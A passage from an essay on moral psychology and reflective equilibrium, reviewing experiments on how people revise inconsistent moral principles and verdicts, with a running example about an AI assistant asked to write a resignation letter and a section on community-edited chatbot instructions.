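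If Dana is certain of the coverage claim, she learns from the confrontation that she has been overconfident and has to lower her confidence in the principle, the judgment, or both from 60 percent. But she could lower both to 50 percent, which is consistent and still favors neither view.

Resolving an inconsistency can lead a person to give up something they know. Kauppinen and Hirvelä argue that someone can know that it is wrong to bomb civilians who pose no threat, even if they also hold a misguided moral theory that conflicts with this judgment. If an interviewer insisted on consistency, the person might keep the theory and give up the judgment.

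The strongest reply is that somebody has to decide whether the assistant writes the letter at once or raises savings first, and leaving the conflict unresolved doesn't tell it which to do. But Dana can recommend an action without changing her mind. She might say that the assistant should raise savings for now, because a short conversation takes the user a minute, while a rash resignation could cost months of income. She would then have decided what to do about the letter while staying at 60 and 60.

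Kumar and May's warning about rationalization applies to anyone who keeps both commitments. Someone who is really uncertain should become less sure of the principle as she meets more cases where it seems wrong, and a researcher can check whether she does.

### How to record a conflict that someone keeps

All four arguments imply that researchers who run such studies must let participants answer that they would leave the conflict unresolved, and must report those answers. Experiments on choice rules suggest that some participants will give this answer, because some people in those experiments knowingly go on breaking rules they endorse.

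Suppose 100 people see a conflict like Dana's. Thirty change their verdict, 20 drop the principle and 50 keep both. An analyst who treats the 50 as missing data will report that 60 percent of participants gave up their verdict, when the true figure is 30 percent, and will leave out the most common response. The organisers of the 1996 disability weights forbade participants from keeping both, which hid the disagreement just as effectively.

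One option labelled "unresolved" would still be too crude, because people leave a conflict alone for different reasons. A survey could offer these:

- I see the conflict, and I am keeping both answers for now.
- I don't think my answers conflict, because the principle does not apply here.
- I think this case is different, but I can't say how.
- I don't understand why my answers are supposed to conflict.

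The second of these denies the coverage claim, so researchers should count it separately from conflicts that people accept and keep. The last one needs a better explanation before anyone counts it as a considered refusal. Only people who skip the question or abandon the survey count as missing data. It would also help to ask how confident people are in the principle, the verdict and the coverage claim, before and after the confrontation. Dana could then report that her confidence has gone from 60 and 60 to 50 and 50. A survey that recorded only which answer she gave up would not show this change.

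## Whether showing people an inconsistency does more than a second look

Dana might change her verdict after the confrontation because she saw the conflict, or just because she was asked again. People often answer differently the second time even when nobody mentions a conflict. To find out what the confrontation adds, a researcher needs a comparison group who answer the same questions again without it.

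The best comparison of this kind so far comes from Luptakova, Voorhoeve and Galizzi's *Fallible but improvable* (2026), presented at the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP). Participants became more consistent when they answered the same questions again, and more so when they saw two equivalent cases side by side. A prompt to check their own consistency had no clear further effect. The inconsistencies were between judgments of cases, so no one had a principle to give up, and the results apply to Dana's conflict only by analogy.

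### How often people change a moral answer anyway

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants made 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, and the researchers shuffled the layout each time to make them harder to recognise.

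Three of the six pairs were easy. Nearly everyone chose the same patient, and individuals gave the same answer about 99 percent of the time. The other three were meant to divide people. In one of them, Patient A would gain 25 years of life from the transplant and had two elderly dependents. Patient B would gain 20 years and had one dependent, but had waited longer and could work more hours afterwards. Participants chose A 63 percent of the time. On average, individuals gave their own more common answer to this pair 86 percent of the time.

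Boerstler and colleagues found that people changed their answers to controversial pairs around 10 to 18 percent of the time when asked again. Their samples were small, with 19 people in the analysis of the first study and 52 in the second. Only five of the 52 answered all six pairs the same way every time.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study with a similar design, found much the same. The 404 people analysed, who had each completed at least three sessions, changed their answers about 6 to 20 percent of the time. They did so least when seven of the eight facts about the patients favoured one of them, and more often when the facts were evenly divided. These 404 were the most persistent of the 1,410 people who started the study, so the general public may change their answers more often.

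These rates are high enough to produce many apparent contradictions. If someone chooses Patient A at random on 86 percent of occasions, any two of her answers will differ about 24 percent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14), and she will look inconsistent even though the two cases are identical.

Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes are more than random noise, because people changed their answers more often when they found the choice hard, weighed more of the facts or took longer to decide. This evidence isn't decisive, since a small random influence is also most likely to change an answer when the choice is close.

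Some of the changes look more systematic. Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session to estimate how much weight the person gave to each fact. Over time, the people with steadier answers came to rely on fewer facts. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have got tired and stopped reading the rest. The researchers concede that they can't tell which from choices alone, and recommend also asking people for their reasons. That would help, but the reasons people give may not be reliable, since participants in Hall and colleagues' magic-trick survey fluently justified answers they had never given.

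The second of Boerstler and colleagues' studies also gave participants a simple second look at each choice, in a window that told them which patient they were about to give the kidney to and let them go back. They went back in fewer than 2 percent of trials, even on the controversial pairs. If most changes between sessions came from misclicks, participants would presumably have gone back more often. But many probably clicked through the window without thinking, since it appeared after every choice.

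### How noise can look like improvement

Random changes can make a useless procedure look effective. Suppose 1,000 people answer two morally equivalent yes/no questions, which have the same correct answer. Each person gets each question wrong 20 percent of the time, at random. Their answers conflict when exactly one is wrong, which happens for 32 percent of people (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 320 of the 1,000.

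Everyone then answers both questions again. Nobody has reflected or remembers their first answers, and the error rate is still 20 percent. Each person again has a 32 percent chance of a conflict, whatever happened the first time:

| | Answers match in round two | Answers conflict in round two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched in round one | 462 | 218 | 680 |
| Conflicted in round one | 218 | 102 | 320 |
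| Total | 680 | 320 | 1,000 |

A researcher who follows up only the 320 people with a conflict will find that 218 of them, or 68 percent, have resolved it. But there is no improvement overall, because another 218 people who were consistent at first now contradict themselves, and the rate of conflict is still 32 percent.

If researchers select people because of an unusual result that was partly luck, those people will tend to get a more ordinary result next time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A confrontation study is especially prone to this problem if it shows a conflict only to the participants who have one and then counts how many of them revise.

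To avoid crediting the confrontation with changes that might have happened anyway, researchers can measure inconsistency in the whole sample, including people who were consistent to begin with. They can also compare the confronted participants with similar people who answered again without a confrontation.

### Asking again, showing the pair, and asking about consistency

Luptakova and colleagues did both. After two exploratory studies with 148 and 451 people, they ran a confirmatory experiment with 1,313, and registered their main analyses in advance. Participants judged five pairs of cases on a six-point scale. The researchers considered the two cases in each pair morally equivalent. In the second round, participants judged all the cases again in one of three ways:

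- Separate evaluation. They saw the cases one after another on separate screens.
- Joint evaluation. They saw the two cases in each pair together on one screen.
- Joint evaluation after a prompt. They first saw their own initial answers and said whether these were consistent with each other. They then judged the pairs together.

The third is the closest to Dana's confrontation, except that Dana's researcher told her that her answers conflicted, and these participants had to work that out for themselves.

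To measure inconsistency, Luptakova and colleagues took the gap between a person's two answers to each pair and added up the five gaps. Someone who gave matching answers throughout would score 0, and someone who went from one end of the scale to the other on every pair would score 25. The results were:

| | Separate | Joint | Joint after prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, round one | 5.11 | 5.10 | 5.26 |
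| Average score, round two | 3.68 | 2.98 | 2.82 |
| Average individual reduction | 23% | 38% | 48% |
| Inconsistent pairs fully resolved | 38% | 52% | 51% |
| Inconsistent pairs left unchanged | 37% | 25% | 29% |

In the first round, 62 percent of pairs were inconsistent, but most of the inconsistencies cannot have been large. Judging from the scores, the two answers in an inconsistent pair differed by about 1.7 points on average, out of a possible 5. Someone who answered 4 to one case and 5 to the other counted as inconsistent, though she may have had the same opinion of both.

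Across the three groups, participants fully resolved 46 percent of the inconsistent pairs, narrowed the gap in another 17 percent, left 30 percent unchanged and made 7 percent worse. These figures alone are weak evidence of improvement, because answers can come to match by chance. In the separate group, 39 percent of all pairs had matched in the first round. If people in that group had answered every pair afresh, with the same chance of matching, about 39 percent of the inconsistent pairs would have come to match, and 38 percent did. The comparison is rough, because some people and some pairs are more prone to conflict than others.

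The average score for the whole sample is much better evidence, because it includes the pairs that were consistent at first and could only get worse. It fell from 5.16 to 3.16, while the corresponding figure in the illustration with 1,000 people did not change. Noise that stays at the same level cannot explain a fall of nearly 40%, so the participants' answers did fit together better in the second round.

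They did so even in the separate group, where the average score fell from 5.11 to 3.68 although nobody pointed out a conflict or showed them the pairs together. But these participants had more than a second look at each case. By the second round they had seen all ten, and some may have noticed which ones were alike.

Luptakova and colleagues worked out each person's percentage reduction and averaged the results, which is not quite the same as measuring the drop in each group's average score. This method gives a lot of weight to people who start with low scores and get worse. Suppose one person goes from 2 to 8 and another from 8 to 2. Their average score is still 5, but their individual reductions are minus 300 percent and plus 75 percent, which average about minus 112 percent. The three groups improved by 28, 42 and 46 percent when measured by the fall in their average scores.

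On either measure, showing the cases together did more than asking again. Individual reductions were on average 15 percentage points larger in the joint group than in the separate group, a statistically significant difference (p < .001). Regression to the mean cannot explain this difference, because it would affect both groups alike. The effect was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation, so many people in the separate group improved more than many in the joint group.

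The evidence that the prompt helped is weaker. The 10-point difference between the two joint groups was not significant (p = .069), though an experiment of this size could miss a small effect. The difference shrinks to about 5 points when measured by average scores, and participants fully resolved almost exactly the same share of inconsistent pairs with the prompt as without it. Asking people about their own consistency probably does not help much, if at all, once they can see both cases.

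Luptakova and colleagues also found that people who openly recognised their inconsistency were more likely to reduce it. However, some recognised it and didn't reduce it, and others reduced it without recognising it. The latter cases count against the idea that people revise mainly because a researcher has made them uncomfortable about a contradiction. Most of the improvement happened without a researcher pointing one out, although some participants may have noticed a contradiction and felt uncomfortable on their own.

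### What a lower score leaves open

Luptakova and colleagues conclude that people can improve their own moral judgments if they get a chance to reconsider, and that researchers shouldn't dismiss those judgments as unreliable just because people's first answers are often flawed. The experiment shows that people became more consistent, but some ways of becoming consistent are more valuable than others.

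Some participants may just have read more carefully the second time. In the illustration, if the error rate fell from 20 to 10 percent in the second round, the share of conflicting pairs would fall from 32 to 18 percent, even if nobody noticed an inconsistency. This would be a real improvement and would fit the view that first answers contain slips, but it would come from the second look rather than from seeing a conflict.

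Others may have changed how they used the scale without changing their opinions. Someone who mildly disapproves of an action might click 4 on one screen and 5 on another. When both cases are on the same screen, she can easily give them the same number. Since the typical gap was small to begin with, this could explain part of the advantage of joint evaluation.

People can also resolve an inconsistency by giving up the better answer. In the illustration, each of the 320 people with a conflict has one right answer and one wrong one. Whether they all correct the wrong answer or all give up the right one, no conflicts remain and the inconsistency score falls to zero. But the share of wrong answers falls from 20 to 4 percent in the first case and rises to 36 percent in the second.

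*You're allowed to be inconsistent*, a post on the blog Minding Our Way, gives an example of how this could happen to someone trying to be fair. Carol is asked how to punish a homeless person who steals $10,000 from a middle-class family, and says five years in prison. She is then asked about an upper-class banker who steals $10 million. Her first impulse is to say about ten years, but she remembers her previous answer and says life. If she did this only to be consistent, she never considered whether five years was too harsh, and she still hasn't worked out what she thinks either thief deserves.

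Joint evaluation, in which participants see two similar cases on one screen, may produce a demand effect. Participants could reasonably guess that the researcher wants matching answers, and give them for that reason. To test for this, a researcher could add some pairs that look similar but differ in a way most people think is morally important. If seeing cases together helps people judge them, participants should judge the cases in these pairs differently. If their answers converge on these pairs too, the display is leading participants to give matching answers whether or not the cases warrant them.

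The revisions may also be short-lived. Both rounds took place within a short online experiment, and the changes that Simon and colleagues found in people's opinions about jobs had mostly faded within a week. A researcher should test both groups again later because, as Boerstler and colleagues' participants show, some answers will change over the following week whatever happened in the experiment. The researcher can then check whether people who saw the pairs together are still more consistent than people who only answered again.

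The 30 percent of inconsistent pairs that participants left unchanged are just as hard to interpret. Luptakova and colleagues take them as evidence that people's pursuit of consistency is limited. This is plausible for people who had openly agreed that they were inconsistent. The others may not have noticed the inconsistency, or may have thought the two cases differed in a way that mattered.

### Why other people's inconsistencies are easier to see

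The prompt may have added little because people have more trouble noticing their own inconsistencies than other people's. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*, by the same researchers and a fourth colleague, found this difference and tested three explanations for it, but none was well supported.

The first was motivated reasoning, in which people overlook their own inconsistencies because they want to think well of themselves. Earlier researchers had argued that people do this less when they have to account for their judgments to others, so the second experiment varied how accountable participants were. This had no effect. The result counts against motivated reasoning only if accountability reduces it. People might protect their self-image without being aware of it, in which case having to explain themselves might change little.

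Another possible explanation is that people make less effort when they check their own answers. They spent less time on them, but this explained little of the difference. Time is an imperfect measure of effort, though, since someone can look at her own answers for a minute without questioning them.

The last explanation was that people have limited insight into how others reason. Dana knows why she treated two cases differently, so her answers may make sense to her, but a stranger's may look contradictory because she cannot see the reasons behind them. The researchers treated low confidence in judging someone's consistency as a sign of limited insight, and found no support for this explanation. But people who misunderstand a stranger's reasons may be confident that they understand them, so the explanation may deserve a better test.

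The same difference appeared for non-moral judgments in the first experiment. This suggests that the cause is not something specific to morality, such as a wish to seem like a good person.

According to LSE's *New paper by Alex Voorhoeve and colleagues in Psychological and Behavioural Science* (2025), the researchers conclude that people should ask others to scrutinise their moral views, rather than that they should be more self-critical. They see the search for consistency as something people do together, even when each person is only trying to sort out their own beliefs. Marius helped his mother in this way when he put a similar case to her. The advice is sensible, although someone who readily finds inconsistencies in other people's answers may also find some that aren't there.

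If other people are better at noticing a conflict, a facilitator who points one out could have a larger effect than the prompt did. Luptakova and colleagues' experiment does not test this, because participants in all three groups worked alone. A fourth group could see the pairs together after another participant had explained why their answers seemed to conflict. If people in this group revised more than those who saw the pairs without comment, the researchers would still need to find out whether the explanation had helped them notice something or just pressured them to agree. To check, the other participant could sometimes raise a false objection about two cases that clearly differ. People who had learned to compare the cases more carefully should reject it.

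## Whether people give up the principle or the verdict

When a verdict conflicts with a principle rather than with another verdict, people seem to give up the principle more often than they change the verdict. The evidence comes mainly from one experiment that let people do either, and the pattern may not hold everywhere, since people in experiments with lotteries more often keep the rule and change their choice. It is also unclear why people give up the principle. They may trust their verdicts more, in which case their revisions are evidence of what they value, or they may never have understood the principle they agreed to, in which case the revisions mostly reflect the questionnaire rather than their values.

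### A conflict about how many people there should be

Schoenegger and Grodeck (2022), in *Concrete Over Abstract*, ran an online experiment with 543 people on population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes and levels of wellbeing. Participants said which principles they endorsed and judged cases where their verdicts might conflict with those principles. The principles included two versions of utilitarianism, a Pareto principle (roughly, that making some people better off and nobody worse off is an improvement) and a person-affecting principle, which denies that we have a reason to create happy people for its own sake.

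One utilitarian principle is the total view, which *Population Ethics*, an article on the website utilitarianism.net, describes as judging populations by the total amount of wellbeing they contain. It sounds reasonable, since more wellbeing is surely better than less. Now compare two populations:

- Population A has 1 million people with wonderful lives, worth 100 units of wellbeing each. The total is 100 million.
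- Population B has 200 million people whose lives are barely worth living, worth 1 unit each. The total is 200 million.

The total view implies that B is better, but many people think A is. Philosophers call this implication the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who endorsed the total view and chose A has a principle–verdict conflict. She could switch to the average view, which ranks A higher, but it also implies that adding people with very good lives makes things worse if those lives are slightly below the average. *Population ethics and conflict-of-value imprecision* argues that the Repugnant Conclusion is a problem for every moral theory on which welfare matters at least when all else is equal. Philosophers have also proved, for several lists of plausible intuitions, that no theory can satisfy every intuition on the list, so a participant can run into a conflict here without having been careless.

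At each conflict, Schoenegger and Grodeck's participants could revoke the principle, revise their verdict, or continue without resolving the conflict. They were significantly more likely to revoke the principle than to revise the verdict, though some did revise the verdict. Allard and Cova, in *What experiments can teach us about justice and impartiality*, call this study a rare example of research on how people handle contradictions between their considered judgments.

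The option to continue is a strength of the design, because the 1996 disability-weight panel had nothing like it. But the three options don't include two that Dana would want: adding an exception to the principle and denying that the principle covers the case. Someone might think that more total wellbeing is better as long as everyone's life is well above the minimum. She would have to revoke the total view or leave the conflict unresolved, even though she agrees with most of what the view implies. People would probably rather have amended some of the principles they revoked.

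### A single case that weakens a rule

Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, studied the rule that in life-or-death situations one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". Most people agree with it, often strongly. But in a dilemma known as Transplant, almost everyone thinks it is wrong to kill one patient and use the organs to save five others.

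In the first experiment, 195 people judged six short scenarios. The last scenario was Transplant for one group and a non-moral story for a control group. Everyone then rated their agreement with six statements, starting with the rule, on a slider with no numbers or marks, which made answers hard to remember and repeat. About six hours later, 67 of the participants came back and rated the rule again without seeing Transplant again.

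People who had read Transplant agreed with the rule less than the control group did. The gap was 0.79 standard deviations straight after the case, which puts the average person in the Transplant group below nearly four-fifths of the control group. After six hours it was 0.59. The change in the Transplant group's ratings over that time was too small to distinguish from chance.

Perhaps people reconsider a rule only when someone asks about it while the case is fresh. A second experiment tested this by asking some participants about the rule only in the later session. It began with 373 people and analysed the 117 who completed both parts. Horne and colleagues reported how often a randomly chosen person from the control group would rate the rule higher than a randomly chosen person from the Transplant group, so 50 percent would mean no effect:

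| When participants rated the rule | Control rating higher |
|---|---|
| Straight after the case | 82% |
| Six hours later, having also rated it earlier | 80% |
| Six hours later, for the first time | 67% |

So the case affected even people who weren't asked about the rule that morning. The effect looks weaker for them, and an early rating may have helped to fix the new opinion. But with only 26 to 36 people in each group, the difference could easily be chance.

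Horne and colleagues doubt that participants were just trying to look consistent. They argue that the other scenarios and statements disguised the purpose of the study, and that people seldom think back to an earlier problem when they face a new one hours later. This is a fair argument, although a story about killing a patient for their organs is easier to remember than most. The six-hour delay was also much shorter than the week that Simon and colleagues waited before asking again.

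The experiments show that reading a case can weaken people's belief in a principle without a facilitator pointing out any conflict. They can't show that people would sooner give up a principle than a verdict, because participants judged Transplant only once and had no chance to change their minds about it. Participants also didn't rate the principle before reading the case, so the change in belief is an inference from the difference between the groups.

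Few participants can ever have had to live by the rule, either. Horne and colleagues expect people with stronger convictions, especially ones they have expressed in public, to deny that the belief applies to the case. A campaigner against "government interference" who supports a ban on some drug might reply that a ban on poison isn't interference, and so keep both the principle and the verdict.

### Rules about worry and concentration

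People also change general rules about non-moral subjects. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, gave participants everyday generalisations, a fact about a particular case, and new information that contradicted what followed from them. In one problem, participants were told that worried people find it hard to concentrate, and that a certain person was worried but could concentrate perfectly well.

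In the first experiment, 62 people explained nine such inconsistencies. Of the explanations that the researchers could classify, 83 percent changed or discarded the general rule, for instance by saying that people with good coping strategies can concentrate despite their worries. The other 17 percent rejected the particular fact, for instance by suggesting that the person was not worried after all. In a second experiment, 60 people received explanations that changed or discarded the rule, from a source described as trustworthy. Of their classifiable revisions, 86 percent were of the broader type, which mostly meant changing a rule. This is less surprising, since the explanations they received were already about how the rule could fail.

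This looks like Schoenegger and Grodeck's result in another field, but the two studies compare different things. Dana's three statements line up with the worry problem like this:

| | Dana's conflict | The worry problem |
|---|---|---|
| Principle or rule | Assistants should not second-guess adults' decisions | Worried people find it hard to concentrate |
| Why it applies here | Raising savings first would be second-guessing | This person is worried |
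| What conflicts with it | The assistant should raise savings first | This person can concentrate |

Vasileiou and colleagues designed the problems so that participants would accept the new information, which is in the bottom row, and choose between the rule and the reason it applied. Similarly, Dana would have to keep her verdict and choose between her principle and the coverage claim. So the study gives no evidence that people prefer to keep their moral verdicts. It does suggest that people who keep a verdict may be more inclined to add an exception to the principle than to argue that it never applied.

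Even this may not carry over to moral principles. Everyone knows that generalisations about worry have exceptions, and one worrier who stays calm is enough to prove it. But a moral principle can be a demand that people often fail to meet, and a verdict that conflicts with it may be mistaken. People may still reason about both in the same way, by looking for whatever made the case special. If Dana says that the user was upset and the decision was hard to reverse, she is doing what participants did when they mentioned coping strategies.

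### Why the principle might go first

People might give up principles because they have better reason to trust their verdicts. Suppose Dana is 60 percent sure of her principle and 90 percent sure of her verdict, and her doubts about the two are independent. She then becomes certain that the principle covers the letter. They can't both be right, so she has to rule out a possibility that she had considered 54 percent likely (0.6 × 0.9). The other 46 percent divides as follows:

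| What remains possible | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict right, principle wrong | 36% | 78% |
| Principle right, verdict wrong | 6% | 13% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 9% |

Her confidence in the verdict falls only from 90 to 78 percent, but her confidence in the principle falls from 60 to 13 percent. Someone who had taken the principle quite seriously could therefore reasonably drop it after one case, as long as she was more confident in her verdict on that case to begin with.

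Some evidence suggests that people hold their verdicts fairly firmly. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), 2,159 people each judged two dilemmas, and some then learned that a case was controversial. After they learned this, 15.9 percent of judgments weakened, compared with 5.3 percent in a control group, so most people were no less sure than before. The experiment didn't test principles in the same way, and they might have held up just as well.

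A less flattering explanation is that people endorsed the principles casually. An earlier record of the population-ethics study, *Reflective Equilibrium Behaviour* (Schönegger and Grodeck, 2022), explains that participants could endorse any number of principles. Agreeing to one more had no consequences until they had to judge a case. Schönegger and Grodeck also varied whether people saw the principles or the cases first, which affected endorsement of both versions of utilitarianism but had no significant effect on the other principles. They take the drop in endorsement as further evidence that people are less willing to accept the principles once they have some cases to judge. The drop does support that conclusion, but it doesn't show whether the cases gave people a reason to reject utilitarianism or just made them read it properly for the first time.

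People may also agree to a stronger statement than they intend. *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium* (2013) discusses people's tendency to accept universal statements that are strictly false, such as "All ducks lay eggs". Male ducks don't, but people seem to hear the sentence as the looser claim that ducks lay eggs. The paper argues that this undermines the immediate justification philosophers think they have for believing general moral principles, since a principle can seem obviously true only because we hear it as a weaker one. A participant who agrees that we should "always" save the most lives may mean only that we generally should.

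This could explain Horne and colleagues' results rather well. They acknowledge that some participants may have read "whatever means necessary" without thinking of acts like killing an innocent person, though they doubt it because the rule mentions life-or-death situations. If those participants were thinking of breaking a speed limit or spending a lot of money, they would have realized after reading Transplant that the words also allow killing. Their ratings would then fall and stay down for hours without any prompting, even though they had not changed their minds about anything.

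The procedure can also make the principle easier to give up. If the total view conflicts with a participant's verdicts on three cases, she can become consistent by revoking one principle or by changing three verdicts. A layout that lets her revoke the principle with one click but makes her reread a case before judging it again would have the same effect. But people don't always try to make as few changes as possible. In Vasileiou and colleagues' third experiment, which replaced the general rules with several specific ones, participants made an average of 2.14 changes in the simplest problems, where one was enough.

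Finally, the percentage of people in a study who give up the principle reflects the choice of cases as much as the people. Philosophers remember Transplant and the Repugnant Conclusion because they are so damaging to the principles they test. Singer, by contrast, designed his drowning child case to make people give up a comfortable verdict about charity. A researcher who used only cases like Singer's might find that people keep their principles, or at least keep them more often.

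### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A researcher could start by asking participants how sure they are of the principle, the verdict and the coverage claim, before anyone mentions a conflict. The participants would then go at random into groups that differ in one respect each:

| Possible reason for dropping principles | What to change | Expected result if the reason is right |
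|---|---|---|
| People trust their verdicts more | Pair principles they are sure of with verdicts they are unsure of | They change more verdicts |
| They endorsed the principle casually | Have them write reasons for and against it before they endorse it | Those who still endorse it drop it less often |
| They misread the wording | Show the most extreme act the principle requires before they endorse it | Fewer endorse it, and those who do seldom drop it |
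| The principle is cheaper to change | Set one principle against one case, with equal effort to change either | They drop fewer principles |
| The cases were chosen to damage principles | Draw cases at random from a large and varied set | They drop fewer principles |

Several of these explanations may be right at once. Writing down reasons could also make a participant notice that she has misread the principle, so it would help to ask her afterwards whether she had meant it to cover cases like this one. All participants should be able to add an exception to the principle or deny that it covers the case, and a comparison group should answer all the questions twice without being told of a conflict.

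The most valuable comparison seems to be between verdicts people are sure of and verdicts they doubt. If people give up principles they were confident of to save verdicts they doubted, something besides the better evidence must be affecting them, whether the wording, the effort or the status of principles in a survey.

### Communities that rewrite a bot's rules

Some software deliberately uses troublesome cases to improve rules. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets online communities design their own chatbots without writing code. Members propose a change to the bot's written instructions, test it, edit it together and put it into use once they broadly agree. The system generates "case-based provocations", which are invented conversations that show how the bot would behave under the current instructions. It selects them to expose gaps between the instructions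 and what members want, or disagreements among members.

Suppose a community for job seekers has told its bot to carry out members' requests without second-guessing them. A provocation might show the bot writing a letter of immediate resignation for someone with no savings. Members can vote on the case and discuss it. They can edit the instruction if they dislike what the bot did, or keep it if the discussion persuades them that the bot was right.

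An earlier system, PolicyCraft, works similarly for a community's own policies. Members write the cases themselves, each describing something a person or organisation might do, and vote on whether the community should permit it. They then revise the policy based on the votes and the discussion.

Kuo and colleagues connect this approach to reflective equilibrium and say that a group may refine its principles, its judgments of cases, or both. In practice, the two systems are designed mainly for revising the rule. Members edit the instructions or the policy, and use the cases to find what needs editing. A member can change their mind about a case, but the result everyone sees is either a new rule or the old one.

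This is sensible for a bot, because its instructions are only a recent draft and members who change them have not given up a moral conviction. In an online experiment, Kuo and colleagues compared their provocations with ordinary test cases. Participants thought the provocations revealed more ways to improve the bot and were more likely to bring out differences of opinion. Six communities on the chat platform Discord then used the system for five days and adapted their bots to their own needs and norms. These results suggest that the tool is useful, but they don't show that a community would revise its values in the same way.

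The coverage claim is unusual here because it comes from a language model, which decides how the instruction applies to each case. If the bot writes the resignation letter without mentioning savings, the members may have a bad rule, or the model may have applied a good rule too literally. In the second case, adding an exception can be the wrong fix. Kuo and colleagues cite earlier research in which people without AI expertise rewrote a prompt to fix one conversation and made the bot worse in others they had not considered. For example, the rule "Always ask about savings before helping someone resign" would fix this letter but annoy a member who is leaving for a better job.

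### Which side ought to yield

How often people drop a principle doesn't show whether they should. Reflective equilibrium gives neither principles nor verdicts automatic priority. Spiekermann, Axelsen and colleagues, in *Directed Reflective Equilibrium*, consider this a serious shortcoming, because the method requires people to remove an inconsistency without specifying what to change. Their alternative still leaves every intuition and principle open to revision, but adds guidance based on the purpose of each case.

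They distinguish two functions of cases. A case can represent moral considerations in a simplified setting, where a theorist adds and removes complications to see what difference they make. It can also elicit an intuition that the theorist uses in an argument, perhaps as provisional support for a claim. Transplant could serve either function. A philosopher might vary the number of patients saved, or have the one patient volunteer, to find out which features matter. Or she might take people's horror at the original story as evidence against the rule about saving the most lives.

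The purpose of a case affects what a conflict puts in doubt. If Dana's case is meant to represent how respect for a decision competes with concern for someone's welfare, the researcher should first check that nothing else is affecting her verdict, such as a suspicion that the user will calm down by morning. If it is meant to elicit an intuition, different wording might have produced a different one, so her verdict deserves more weight if it stays the same when the case is reworded. Neither check favours the principle or the verdict in advance.

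Spiekermann and colleagues wrote their proposal for moral theorists, who can apply its guidance to their own views. In an interview, only the researcher would know what the case is for. If he tells Dana that her verdict is the weaker of her two answers, he may be right, but he has also largely decided which one she revises.

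## Whether people regard breaking a rule they endorse as a mistake

Schoenegger and Grodeck's participants were more likely to give up a principle than to change a verdict. In the best-known experiment of this kind with gambles, participants mostly kept the rule and changed the choice instead. Experiments with gambles follow the same steps as Dana's interview, and they have two advantages over most studies of moral views: many pay participants according to their answers, and independent teams have reanalysed, repeated and redesigned the main one.

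Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) report that experiment in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. They call breaking a rule a mistake if the person would stop breaking it once she understood the rule and what it implied for her choices. This definition is close to Gilboa's test of irrationality. If she understands and stands by her choice, she breaks the rule intentionally. Later research teams disagree about how often people break rules by mistake and how often they do so intentionally.

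### Two rules and some reasons to break them

Transitivity says that someone who prefers A to B, and B to C, should prefer A to C. It is hard to imagine anyone breaking this rule on purpose, but there can be a reason to. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, used these three gambles, in which chance picks a column and each gamble pays the amount shown there:

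| Gamble | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| B | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| C | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Suppose someone choosing between gambles wants to avoid regret. She takes B over A because she would hate to get €5 when she could have had €14. She takes C over B because she would hate to get €3 when she could have had €9. But she takes A over C because she would most regret getting €9 and missing €24, so her preferences form a circle. In an earlier experiment that Herweg and colleagues cite, 21 of 100 people made circular choices like these among gambles with the same pattern.

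The usual objection is that she could lose money indefinitely. If she pays a few cents each time to swap A for B, B for C and C for A, she ends up with her original gamble and less money. She can reply that nobody is offering her these swaps, and that how much she likes a gamble depends on what she gives up for it.

Independence, as in Gilboa's example, requires a person to ignore whatever two gambles have in common when choosing between them. Take these two choices:

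1. $10 for certain, or an 80 percent chance of $15.
2. A 25 percent chance of $10, or a 20 percent chance of $15.

Suppose someone chooses between a certain $10 and an 80 percent chance of $15, and then between a 25 percent chance of $10 and a 20 percent chance of $15. In the second choice, both options have a 75 percent chance of paying nothing, and otherwise give her what she would have got in the first choice (25 percent of 80 percent is 20 percent). The independence axiom says that adding the same chance of nothing to both options shouldn't change which one she prefers, so if she takes the certain $10, she should also take the 25 percent chance of $10. But people often take the certain $10 and then the 20 percent chance of $15. They can say that they valued certainty, and that the second choice offers none.

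In the 1950s, the economist Maurice Allais defended choices that the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice ruled out. Savage made one of these choices himself when Allais tested him, then changed his answer and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais did not consider Savage's first answer a mistake.

### Arguing with people about their choices

In a 1968 experiment, K. R. MacCrimmon gave people choices that tempted them to break several rules, discussed the results with them, and let them change their answers. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalyze Nielsen and Rehbeck's data and report a new experiment. They say that early work like MacCrimmon's suggested people found transitivity compelling and wanted to correct their violations. They add that the early studies were small, offered weak incentives or none, and often let the experimenter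 guide the discussion. It can be hard to tell a researcher in person that you don't want to change your preferences.

In 1974, Slovic and the psychologist Amos Tversky used written arguments instead of conversation. They asked people to choose between gambles like Allais's, showed them arguments for and against their choice, and let them choose again. Few people changed their answers, and many kept breaking the independence rule. The study had only 29 participants and used hypothetical gambles, but researchers came to see such violations mainly as stable preferences.

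Humphrey and Kruse have since confirmed the result in two larger studies (2024 and 2025) that meet modern experimental standards. According to Herweg and colleagues, participants received arguments that challenged their earlier choices in that situation, and often stood by choices that broke the rule.

These studies show that a reasonable argument for independence fails to persuade many people. They don't show whether people regard breaking a rule *they endorse* as a mistake, because nobody asked participants beforehand whether they accepted the rule in general, and any who didn't accept it had no conflict to resolve.

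### Endorsing the rule first

Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment began with that question. Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, went through three stages.

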